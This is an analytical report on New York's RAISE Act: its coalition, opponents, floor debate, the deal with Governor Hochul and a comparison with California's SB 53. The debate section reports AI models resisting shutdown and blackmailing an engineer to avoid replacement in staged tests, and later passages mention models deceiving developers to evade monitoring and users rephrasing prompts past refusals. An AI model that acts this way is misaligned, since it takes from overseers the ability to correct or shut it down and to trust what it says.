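The clearest evidence of union support came after the bill passed. In November 2025, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025) made the case for signing it. Wayne Spence leads the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, and the state AFL-CIO put the article on its website. Bores and Spence argued that public employees should want AI to develop safely because their basic job is to protect the public. Unions also had a more direct interest in AI. New York had recently barred the state from using it to replace government workers, and Bores, who says he came out of the labor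 movement, thought this protection made workers more willing to learn the tools.

In the Fortune article *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, Gioino (2026) put the whole coalition at 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. That count covers the campaign until Hochul signed the bill, so it may include groups that joined after June.

The mention of schools matters because a parents' group worried about classroom chatbots would get nothing directly from a law about weapons and billion-dollar crimes. Such a group might still join to establish that a state could regulate AI companies at all, or because it expected help with its own bill later. This made the coalition broader, but it also means the 55 organizations did not necessarily all share Bores's worries about catastrophe.

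### Memos and emails

At the end of his talk, Bores recruited supporters by showing two QR codes on the screen. The first led to a form that helped organizations write a memo of support, a short letter to the legislature in which a group says who it is, what it does and why it wants the bill. The second was for individuals, who entered their home address in a form that identified their Assembly member and senator and wrote an email to both.

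Anyone who ran an organization with a view on AI could send a memo, even from outside New York. Bores needed New Yorkers to send the emails, so he asked researchers elsewhere to pass the link to family and friends in the state. He had made the same appeal on the podcast in May, when he also suggested that listeners ask their legislators to co-sponsor the bill.

Bores said a few dozen constituents or a handful of experts can make an impression in Albany. Members of Congress receive far more messages, he argued, while most state legislators "answer our own phones and answer our own email." This is plausible, particularly for a subject that few legislators had studied. But form emails are easy to recognize and discount, and the rise from 17 co-sponsors to 47 could owe as much to Bores asking colleagues in the hallway.

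Bores also tried to win over people who had reservations about the bill. He thought researchers tend to hold back from politics because they disagree with some clause or dislike sweeping statements, and he told them that he didn't agree with every word of the bill either. He warned podcast listeners that if people who wanted some regulation stayed silent because they disagreed with the last 10 or 20 percent, they would get "absolutely nothing."

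### Who opposed it

No individual company had come out publicly against the bill by early June, Bores said, but a number of trade associations had.

Tech:NYC was the most prominent of these in New York. Its members include Google and Meta, both of which the bill would have covered, so a company could stay silent under its own name while its association lobbied against the bill. Bores therefore urged people at large companies, or at startups that belonged to an association, to ask their bosses how the company was voting within the association. It was a clever request, because AI companies employ many people who worry about AI safety and may never have heard of Tech:NYC.

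The AI Alliance also campaigned against the bill, as did Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published the day before the vote, Rinehart (2025) called the bill's goal admirable but said the bill risked "turning a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden." The California venture capital groups that had declined to exchange edits with Bores were also hostile to the bill.

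In 2026, Bores told Gioino that the opposition had always been "a small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no regulation of AI at all. That isn't accurate. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, told WRVO that her organization did not oppose state regulation, although it would prefer a national standard. It wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions about health care. Google and Meta may have liked this position because it would leave their models unregulated, but it is still a position on how to regulate. Bores had been more generous in May 2025, when he said the labs were "not the enemy."

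### The votes

In the bill's first recorded vote, the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee approved it unanimously, with support from members of both parties. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates the committee's report to May 29. The committee approved the May version, which still had the annual audit and the worker protection, so some Republicans had backed a stronger bill than the one that reached the floor.

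Little happened in public for the next two weeks. Bores told the researchers not to worry, because the legislature "likes to leave all of our work for the last minute" and most bills that would pass were in the same position.

On June 12 the Senate took the bill from its Internet and Technology Committee, which had held it since March without voting on it, and sent it to the Rules Committee, which approved it 20 to 0. (Bores had told the researchers that the Senate had no Rules Committee.) The full Senate then passed it 58 to 1, according to PRIA. The Assembly substituted it for Bores's own bill and passed it the same day, by 119 to 22 according to news accounts.

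At least 17 Republicans voted for the bill in the Senate, where Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, and at least 16 did in the Assembly, where Democrats held 103 of 150. These minimums assume that every Democrat voted yes. Many more Republicans voted for the bill than had sponsored it, so Bores had better grounds for calling it "bipartisan" than he'd had before the vote.

He used it in a post at 2:31 the next morning, announcing that the bill had passed. He wrote that developers had promised to keep people safe and that "this bipartisan bill ensures they keep that promise."

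## The charge that legislators misunderstood the technology, and the Assembly floor debate of June 2025

When Nathan Labenz introduced Bores on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025, he said one reason the United States had no real law on frontier AI was legislators' "very healthy fear" that they didn't understand the technology well enough. Labenz, who has spent most of his adult life arguing against premature regulation, thought Bores was "perhaps the tech savviest and friendliest legislator the industry could hope for."

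The bill's critics still thought Bores had got the technology wrong. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, wrote to the leaders of both houses on June 10, two days before the vote. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute published his op-ed the next day. In its strongest form, their charge was that the bill relied on the number of operations in a training run, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. They also objected that the bill focused its duties on models, when much of what keeps a model from hurting anyone happens in the systems around it.

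### Is computation a bad proxy?

In its letter, the AI Alliance (2025) called the operations threshold arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk." It argued that developers can build more powerful models with less computation as AI becomes more efficient, and that small models were already competing with the largest ones. It concluded that the bill was "obsolete before it is even voted on."

The premise is right. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and that researchers halve the requirement every year. By 2027 it takes 10^26. The threshold covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could build the model that year without crossing it.

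But the conclusion doesn't follow. In this example the bill would still have covered whoever reached the ability first, and everyone else would have had two years' warning. The threshold also determines which companies have to write a plan and run tests, not which models are dangerous, and a company whose model does well on those tests can release it. A fairly crude measure is good enough for that, just as a city might inspect every building over ten stories without believing they are all unsafe.

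The objection is much stronger against the bill as a permanent rule, because cheaper models would eventually have the same abilities and the distillation clause would have covered few of them. To keep up, the legislature would have to change the threshold or find a better measure every few years, and the AI Alliance didn't suggest one.

### Is the model the right place to regulate?

Rinehart objected that the bill treated AI models themselves as "the key leverage point for ensuring safety." He cited the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can easily misuse even a model that its developer has made safe. Rinehart argued that training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents, such as bad advice, and does much less to stop someone who wants to build a bomb. He pointed out that the leading companies were therefore adding content filters,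 human oversight and live monitoring around their models.

This is a good description of how companies protect a model. A developer can train it to refuse questions about weapons, but a determined user will keep rephrasing the question until one version works. A separate filter reads the question and the answer and can block either one. If the training stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and the filter stops 90 percent of the rest, only 1 in 100 gets through. (The real figure would usually be worse, because a phrasing that fools the model often has some chance of fooling the filter too.)

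That criticism describes the bill poorly, though. The bill required developers to explain how they would reduce the risk of critical harm but let them choose the method, so a plan could have relied mostly on filters and monitoring. The criticism is strongest for open models, which people can run without the filters.

Rinehart also saw a contradiction in requiring both an audit and a separate test of reasonableness. "Either the audit is thorough enough to flag unreasonable risks or it isn't," he wrote. But an audit checks whether a company follows its plan, and the plan itself can be bad. He asked why a company with working safety procedures should keep records for five years, but without records nobody outside the company can tell whether the procedures work.

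Bores had removed the audit from the bill two days before the op-ed appeared. Rinehart also described fines of 5 and 15 percent of computing costs, which the May amendment had replaced with fixed sums. The bill had changed twice in under four weeks, so these mistakes were easy to make, but they are awkward in an article arguing that the law couldn't keep up with the market.

The AI Alliance had evidently read the newest text, because it criticized wording that first appeared on June 9 about whether a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented a harm. It called these concepts "untested". They are new to AI, but for well over a century courts have been asking what a defendant should have foreseen.

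It also complained that developers would have to assess "an indefinite range of downstream uses." That overstates the task, since the bill dealt only with weapons of mass destruction and very serious crimes that a model commits more or less by itself. Even so, a developer can't list every way that strangers might combine its model with other tools. That difficulty comes from the technology, and it would exist under any law that requires a risk assessment before release, or for a careful company under no law at all.

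### Objections about money and jurisdiction

Much of the other opposition had little to do with how AI works. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a backer of the American Innovators Network, which was reportedly planning a campaign costing at least six figures against this and other New York AI bills, according to Transformer. Bores also said people from the firm were calling New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out against his bill. The network warned on its website, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens" and drive businesses out of the state. Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, called it an eviction notice for AI startups.

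A startup that had spent less than $100 million on training frontier models had no duties under the bill, so these warnings are wrong if they refer to direct costs. The AI Alliance described a more plausible indirect effect. A company that gives its models away might decide that New York was too much trouble and forbid New Yorkers to use them, and local startups would then have to pay for an alternative or use older models. That is a prediction about how companies would respond to legal risk, which machine learning experts have no special ability to judge.

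The Chamber of Progress also called the bill "rushed." Transformer disagreed, since it had first written about the bill in January. Both have a point, because the idea was a year old, but the houses voted three days after the text was finalized.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, was probably the critic best placed to find a technical mistake, since his company trains the kind of model that the bill covered. But the concerns he posted after the vote were mainly legal:

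- some key definitions were so broad or unclear that companies would struggle to know how to comply,
- a company might not get a chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state took action,
- 72 hours was a very short time in which to report a safety incident, and companies might report too much and be distracted from the serious cases,
- the state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he thought was a real risk to smaller companies.

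Bores replied that parts of this were "misleading and/or inflammatory." He said the bill applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on computation for final training runs, that courts typically save the largest fines for severe violations, and that companies needed to file only a short initial report. New York's financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within the same 72 hours. He thought giving companies a right to fix problems before being penalized would make enforcement ineffective.

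Bores was right about the size of the companies. Clark was right about what the bill said on fines, while Bores was predicting what judges would do. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, with no lower maximum for minor ones, so a court could in theory have imposed a large fine for a small failure. Legislators later cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

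The complaint about reporting was partly technical. Engineers may need weeks to work out whether a model's odd behavior came from a bug, an attack or the model itself. Governor Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a reporting deadline that runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm commentary, argued that timing remained a problem for incidents that are hard to diagnose, and that the law seemed to give no protection to a company that reported in good faith and later had to correct itself. A sentence in the statute could provide that protection, and drafting it would take more legal than technical expertise.

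### Ninety minutes on the Assembly floor

On June 12, Bores answered colleagues' questions about the bill for roughly an hour and a half. Republicans asked the hardest questions, and most of these were simpler than the ones in the letters.

Jake Blumencranz of Long Island asked about the threshold for critical harm. He said a model that took down a plane with 87 passengers wouldn't meet it, but one that took down a plane with 110 would. Bores answered that common law already dealt with liability after an accident, and that the bill was about extreme cases developers should plan for. He said the bill had to set the threshold somewhere. "So it's not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary," Blumencranz said. Bores more or less agreed: "any time you choose any number, right, you're making a choice."

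That was an honest answer, and knowing more computer science would not have given him a better reason for choosing 100. But Bores could have said more about the planes. A developer writing a safety plan doesn't know how many people will be on board, so a model that might crash a plane carrying 87 people might also crash one carrying 110. The plan and the ban on release would deal with both risks in the same way. If a model had crashed the smaller plane on its own, the developer would probably have had to report it, since the crash would be strong evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. How the deaths happened also mattered more than their number. If a human hijacker had merely asked a chatbot for advice, neither crash would have met the definition of critical harm.

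His remark about the common law was less convincing, because three days earlier he had introduced A8833, the bill to make developers strictly liable for some harms. That bill was only worth passing if existing law left some victims without a remedy.

Brian Maher, from the Hudson Valley, asked about ordinary software. Suppose he used an Excel spreadsheet to put 500 companies in alphabetical order, and the order happened to disadvantage an ethnic group whose names tend to start with certain letters. Could he be penalized? Bores said no, for four reasons:

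- the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue,
- sorting a list in Excel wouldn't meet the general definition of artificial intelligence,
- Excel was certainly not a frontier model, which took 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million to train,
- nothing in the bill dealt with bias or discrimination, which he called real problems for other legislation.

The first reason doesn't settle much, because the attorney general could still seek penalties, but any of the other three is enough. Sorting falls far short on the third, since an efficient program needs about 4,500 comparisons to sort 500 names. If each comparison counts as an operation, Maher would have to sort his list about 20 sextillion times to reach 10^26, and none of that sorting would train a model. Microsoft sells an AI assistant that works inside Excel, so a spreadsheet user might be using a very large model, but the bill's duties would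 fall on the company that developed the model, not the user.

Bores's training helped most in this exchange. Maher's worry was based on a factual mistake about what the bill covered, and Bores could identify it immediately and explain it in several ways. A well-briefed lawyer could have given the same answer, though probably not as quickly.

Daniel Norber, another Long Island Republican, worried that the bill would frighten people. He brought up *Terminator 2* and said that with this bill New York would be "admitting that we need to protect ourselves from biological warfare." He also asked whether other states were considering similar laws and whether existing federal agencies could handle the problem. Bores called the last point a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies." His reply alluded to the fact that Norber's own party controlled them, but it didn't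 explain what powers they lacked. OpenAI had already announced that its models were close to helping novices with biological threats, so the bill would probably not have been the first New Yorkers heard of the risk.

Mary Beth Walsh, from the Saratoga area, asked whether a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that it would. She also asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York. He said it would help, and his reason was roughly that it would save the industry from itself. A few days later, he expanded on the federal question, telling WXXI News (2025) that federal officials were "taking their time" and that the beauty of the federal system was that states could experiment.

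A year or two of this experiment would show how many hours companies spend on compliance and whether they withhold models from the state. But even if New York went five years without an AI disaster, nobody would know whether the law had prevented one, because disasters of this size should be rare anyway. Walsh's question about which government should act would still be political, since knowing how a transformer works doesn't help anyone decide how long to wait for Congress.

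Lester Chang of Brooklyn, who mentioned his own training in AI and cybersecurity, expected large companies to sell the technology to consumers and businesses, including the fashion industry. The only dangers he saw were scams and the theft of secrets and money. "But I don't see deaths," he said. Bores replied that he was more concerned about bioterrorism, and that he was excited about what AI could do for cyber defense.

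Chang assumed that a product is dangerous only if the company behind it has bad intentions. But the bill's main scenario required only a careless developer and a malicious customer. Rinehart's more sophisticated version of Chang's doubt was that the real danger lies in access to the materials for a weapon, so AI changes little.

Some invented numbers show why this doesn't quite work. Suppose 1 in 10 would-be attackers could get the materials for a biological weapon, and 1 in 100 could work out what to do with them. If the two are unrelated, 1 in 1,000 could do both. If a model then explains the method well enough that 1 in 10 can follow it, 1 in 100 could do both, ten times as many, even though the materials are no easier to get. Rinehart would be right if the materials were impossible to obtain, or if the hardest part was laboratory skill that no chatbot can teach. How much a model helps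 is an empirical question, and experts disagreed about it in June 2025, so Bores could describe the danger to Chang but couldn't prove how large it was.

He also missed the easier reply that the bill covered Chang's worry, at least in its extreme form. A model that stole $1 billion without meaningful human involvement would have caused a critical harm under the bill.

Michael Novakhov, also of Brooklyn, asked what the bill was trying to prevent. Bores again mentioned bioterrorism, then said that models sometimes refuse to be shut down and have gone as far as blackmailing developers. Both behaviors had occurred in tests. Palisade Research had reported the shutdown failures, and Anthropic had reported the blackmail in May. Anthropic's test gave a model invented emails that revealed an engineer's affair and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. No model had blackmailed a real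 engineer, but an Assembly member who heard only Bores's short version could have thought that one had. The findings were still relevant because the bill required developers to test whether a model might evade their control, and they would do so with staged tests like these.

Steven Otis, a Westchester Democrat, spoke in favor of the bill.

The debate probably didn't change many votes. Many people believe that members decide how to vote before a floor debate begins, and the result here was hardly in doubt, since a bill needs 76 votes in the Assembly and Democrats held 103 seats. The debate is better evidence of how well Bores understood his bill than of how he got it passed.

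### One full-time employee

When members worried about the burden on companies, Bores replied that "what came in as an opposition memo" had estimated that complying would take one full-time employee. He cited this estimate several times during the ninety-minute debate.

The memo appears to have been Rinehart's, though at least one listener took "they" to mean the AI developers. An opponent's low estimate is usually good evidence, because opponents have every reason to exaggerate, and an estimate from a developer would have been very good evidence. But Rinehart had no frontier model or compliance department, and he hadn't asked a company that had them.

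Rinehart got his numbers by asking several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which Rinehart described as "effectively requiring a full-time employee." For each later year they ranged from 280 to 1,600. A full-time year is about 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours), so the estimates work out as follows:

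| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.5 employees | 1.4 employees |
| Each later year | 0.1 employees | 0.8 employees |

Bores therefore quoted the first-year figure fairly, and could have claimed a lower one for later years. The problem is the method, because a language model estimates compliance hours by producing a plausible number from what people have written about similar work, without timing anyone. Several models trained on similar text can all be wrong in the same direction. Rinehart thought the wide range showed "fundamental uncertainty." He had used the method before on three other AI bills and warned that official cost projections might be too optimistic.

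Rinehart described fines and audits from the March version of the bill. If he also gave the models that version, the estimate included work on audits that companies no longer had to commission, so it might be slightly too high for the June text.

Other considerations suggest that the estimate was much too low. The bill required developers to protect their models even from capable foreign governments, and one person cannot defend a company's weights against Chinese intelligence while also writing the safety plan. Companies would want to protect their weights anyway, so the bill isn't responsible for all of that cost. But the largest cost might be lost sales. If a company had to hold back a model for two months because the risk was unreasonable, the lost sales could easily exceed a lifetime of salaries.

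The figure can't support the claim that one employee would be enough, but the more modest claim that companies could afford the paperwork doesn't depend on it. If writing the plan, keeping the records and reporting incidents took ten people at $400,000 each, the yearly cost would be $4 million, or 4 percent of the minimum a company had to have spent on training before the bill applied to it. Bores could have made that argument with figures from the bill, and it would have been harder to refute than one that relied on quoting an opponent.

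It is a little odd that the legislator with a master's degree in computer science repeated a language model's guess as if it were an accountant's estimate. He may not have known where the number came from, but Rinehart had explained his method in the op-ed, published the day before.

### How accurate was Bores?

The most obvious evidence against Bores is that he repeatedly gave the bill's threshold in parameters on the podcast in May. Three weeks later, on the Assembly floor, he correctly gave it in FLOPs when answering a question about spreadsheets that he could hardly have prepared for. The podcast error was almost certainly a repeated slip of the tongue.

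His critics made similar mistakes in writing. In a letter on behalf of model developers and academic experts, the AI Alliance complained that FLOPs were a poor technical measure for the bill to use, and described them as "the number of mathematical equations used to train an AI model." FLOPs are arithmetic steps, not equations. It would be silly to conclude from such mistakes that either the AI Alliance or Bores doesn't understand computing.

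His other errors on the podcast, about distilled models and cyber risks, concerned what the bill required. These matter more than the wrong unit to someone trying to comply with the law, because a listener could not have spotted them without reading the bill closely. People make this kind of mistake when they are keeping several drafts in mind.

On the floor, Bores made no comparable error about what the text covered. His weakest moments came when he left out that the blackmail happened in a staged test, that the estimate of one employee came from chatbots, and that he himself thought liability law needed fixing. Each omission made his case sound stronger. That is normal in a debate, but the viewers who were impressed by his command of the subject should not have treated him as a neutral expert.

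Bores has said he doesn't claim to be the foremost safety researcher, but he knew the field well enough to follow its findings and explain them without notes, which is more than most legislators could do. The people who run the experiments are the ones to judge whether a particular model can help a novice make a virus, or whether a refusal to shut down in a test predicts anything about real use, and they still disagreed.

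### The same bill in the Senate

Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the same text in the Senate, is a rough comparison. He is a lawyer who was counsel to Brooklyn's borough president before he entered the Senate, and he has no technical career like Bores's. The Senate passed the bill on the same day as the Assembly, with only one senator voting against it, compared with 22 Assembly members.

Senator Gounardes's public case relied less on explaining the technology. In his statement after the vote, he used the seatbelt comparison and promised that big AI developers would have to plan how to stop people from doing harm with their products. But his office had done some technical reading. The version of the press release on the New York State Senate's website links to OpenAI's published safety tests of its o3 and o4-mini models, an OpenAI report on malicious uses of its products, and a Microsoft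 post about criminals abusing generative AI.

The degree gave Bores some authority in the press. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* mentioned it in the same sentence as his statement that he had narrowed and simplified California's bill and the fact that the industry still opposed the result.

Comparing the two votes suggests that the person asking for the votes didn't need to be a technologist, though the comparison is imperfect because the chambers have different members and habits, and Gounardes was asking senators to approve a text that Bores had largely drafted. Bores's knowledge had its clearest effect months earlier, when he was deciding what to put in the bill, such as the rule on models that companies use only internally, which legislators could vote for without knowing why it was there.

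## From passage to signature, June to December 2025

The legislature held the bill for 180 days after the vote. According to Plural Policy, it delivered the bill to Governor Hochul on December 9, and she signed it on December 19. For most of that half-year, Bores and Gounardes were trying to persuade Hochul, who had not taken a position when the bill passed and had no deadline to act until she received it.

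### Quoting the industry back to itself

On July 31, the bill's sponsors responded to a warning from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that "the world is not taking us seriously." In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), they said that Altman was right, that they took the threat very seriously, and that this was why they had introduced the bill.

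This was a good answer to anyone who doubted the danger. According to Transformer, the Chamber of Progress had told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency". Altman, whose company the bill would probably cover, was now describing an urgent danger. But he had not endorsed the RAISE Act, and someone can think the danger is real and still want Congress to deal with it, or want a different law.

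Three weeks later, the sponsors shifted from arguing that the bill was needed to arguing that companies could comply with it. The statement on Gounardes's Senate page said that developers' acceptance of the European Union's code of practice proved it was "always a lie" to call safety rules unworkable. This was an overstatement, since Meta, which the bill would also have covered, had refused to sign the code.

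In a Buffalo News op-ed on November 14, Bores and the union leader Wayne Spence compared the bill to building codes, which "don't stop construction", and to inspections for asbestos and lead. The comparison fits the bill Bores introduced in March better than the version that went to Hochul. A building code tells the builder what wiring to use, and the city inspects the work. The RAISE Act let each company write its own safety protocol, and in June Bores had removed the requirement for outside audits.

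### The campaign against the bill

The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, did much of the visible lobbying. Transformer found that it signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times, and it spent at least $57,000 on Facebook ads. One contract provided for "hyperlocal activation services," which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI."

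The AI Alliance, a group of tech companies and academic institutions, also advertised against the bill. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the group probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in about a month on ads that may have reached more than two million people. The universities' involvement is a little surprising because the bill exempted their academic research, though a university that relies on freely released models might still worry that fewer would be available.

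The sponsors' press release on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), said that opponents had spent "millions." The spending that Transformer and The Verge traced in New York totals roughly $400,000. The larger figure could be right if it includes companies' own lobbyists or the super PAC's campaign against Bores, but the release didn't break it down.

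In October, Bores told Transformer that groups which had lost the argument wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money." The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that Bores himself co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant on October 3 that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. Hochul also went to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed the super PAC, and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC. Such fundraising is routine in New York politics, and nobody has shown that either event changed the governor's mind, but it complicates Bores's account, in which the money was all on the other side.

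Of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, as did 84 percent of New Yorkers in polls. The Tech Oversight Project helped organize a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents, but it was dated December 12, after she had already sent the sponsors her terms.

### Bargaining with Hochul

Hochul's draft crossed out the whole bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that she proposed replacing it with wording taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53. Bores and Gounardes had explicitly wanted a stronger law than California's, according to City & State. One person who had seen the governor's edits guessed that the super PAC had scared her, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

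For a while neither side compromised. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes Hochul treating her draft as a best offer and legislators being unable to accept it. The alternative was reportedly a veto, which the legislature would not have overridden, so Bores could not hold out for the text passed in June. He had some leverage because Hochul was running for re-election and the bill was popular. On December 11, President Trump also issued an executive order against state AI laws, so a veto that month would have made Hochul, a Democrat, look as if she were obeying him.

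The sponsors won back four things that were not in California's law:

- companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days, and the clock would also start when a company reasonably believed that one had occurred,
- safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, where California asks how it "approaches" them,
- a new state office, paid for by the developers, would oversee the law and could write further rules,
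- the maximum fine for a repeat violation would be $3 million, compared with California's $1 million.

The first of these keeps the June bill's deadline almost word for word. The second is less of a gain than it looks, because the June bill required a plan to describe *reasonable* protections that would appropriately reduce the risk. The final law drops that test, so a company can describe a poor plan in detail.

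Bores and Gounardes gave up the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, which Bores had defended on the podcast in May with his comparison to tobacco. They also gave up the test based on training costs and most of the list of incidents companies would have to report. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view."

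It's hard to say which of these results were Bores's own. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), he said the final week's negotiations were between himself, Hochul and Gounardes. MultiState credits the compromise to Bores and the governor, while City & State credits legislative leaders. The accounts do show that he took part in the negotiations and chose to accept the result. In October he had said of state and federal laws that "the optimal version is one that exists," and he seems to have applied the same principle in December.

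### The June bill, the final law and SB 53

Bores introduced the replacement on January 6, 2026, as A9449, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Hochul signed the identical Senate bill in March. The table compares the replacement with the text that passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), and with the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

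| | June bill | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as amended law |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Unreasonably risky model | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Scale of disaster | 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Same as amended law |
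| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Report if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | No report required | No report required |
| Reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
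| Special whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million each |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The amended law also renames a safety plan a "frontier AI framework", critical harm "catastrophic risk", and a safety incident a "critical safety incident". The change to "critical safety incident" matters much more than the other two.

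### Who is covered now

The switch from training costs to revenue frees some companies from the law's full requirements and subjects others to them. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, run by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which sells nothing but is thought to be doing large training runs. The June bill would have applied to it in full once it had spent $100 million on frontier models. Under the amended law, a company with no revenue that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish a short report about each model it releases and tell the state about incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan. The law's main penalties apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if a smaller one ignored these duties.

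Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million. The June bill would not have covered the company, because the model cost less than $100 million, but the amended law covers it fully. The new test covers established companies that train models cheaply but misses well-funded startups with little revenue. It also misses Chinese developers with low revenue, as City & State pointed out. The amended law therefore leaves unsolved the DeepSeek problem that Bores had tried to address with his clause on distillation.

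The amended law is broader than the June bill in a few ways. It lists cyberattacks explicitly, and it treats a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk even if the model commits no crime. The threshold for deaths and injuries is about half what it was, so the 87 passengers on the plane that Jake Blumencranz asked about on the Assembly floor would now exceed it.

### Reporting after the harm

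In May 2025, Bores cited China stealing a company's code as an example of something the company would have to report. Under the amended law, it would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft caused death or injury.

The law now recognizes four kinds of incident. Three require that harm has already happened: theft or tampering that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

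If a foreign intelligence service copied a model that could help make a virus, the June bill would have required the company to tell the state within 72 hours. The state could then have warned federal agencies and hospitals while the thieves were working out how to use the model. The amended law requires no report until people fall ill, and then only if someone connects the illness to the stolen model. The 24-hour rule wouldn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

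The San Francisco Public Press argues that this turned an early warning system into a way of documenting disasters. That is nearly right, but the clause on deceptive models is a valuable exception, because a company might be the only party to see that kind of behavior. The criticism is fair for theft, where the deal reopened a loophole found in California's bill. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, said the sponsors had worded the original provision to close it.

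The 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors presented as one of their main victories, applies to far fewer events than it did in the bill passed in June. The New York Law Journal (2025) wrote soon after the signing that industry failed to get the longer deadline but succeeded in limiting reports to the more egregious cases.

### What is left of the ban

Losing the ban on unsafe releases weakened the act less than some accounts suggest, such as City & State's report that the agreed language would only require a warning in the safety plan. A large developer has to comply with its plan, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For example, a company breaks the law if it promises not to release a model that gives novices real help with a virus and then releases one that failed that test.

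If a company's plan is lax and its model passes the easy tests it sets, the state has no grounds to object to the release, however dangerous the model is. A company can also loosen a strict plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days of the change.

The penalties shrank too. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from about a week's revenue to less than a day's. The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop. The amended law provides only for fines, although she might be able to get such an order under other state law.

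One of Bores's more technical concerns, the risk from models that a company uses only internally, survived in a weaker form. The June bill's ban had covered these models. The amended law doesn't restrict internal use, but the safety plan has to address its risks, and large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The wording of these requirements came from California.

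### Weakened, or the most comprehensive in the country?

On the day of the signing, Bores said the sponsors had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like." He also said they had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the bill by executive action. That claim was premature, because the order threatened states with lawsuits that could still come. In his January newsletter, *The Bores Brief*, Bores (2026) called the Act "the most comprehensive AI transparency and safety law in the country."

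California had the only other law of this kind at the time, so the claim means that New York's was more comprehensive than SB 53, and on the whole it was. New York has the shorter deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations and the new office. It also requires large developers to file a statement of their major owners every two years, and charges $1,000 a day for failing to file. But California protects employees who report catastrophic risks and makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for them, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

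That gap matters because neither state requires an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observed that California would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies were following their plans. New York copied that arrangement but left out the whistleblower protections, although its general labor law covers some whistleblowers.

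The judgement that the law was weakened is also correct, and the sponsors did little to make this clear. Their December 19 press release cited the June bill's number but described the negotiated terms, including the $3 million fine. It presented that fine as an increase over California's and didn't mention that the bill both houses had passed allowed $30 million. Tech:NYC, which had lobbied against the bill, called the alignment with California "a positive step" and thanked the governor (Tech:NYC, 2025).

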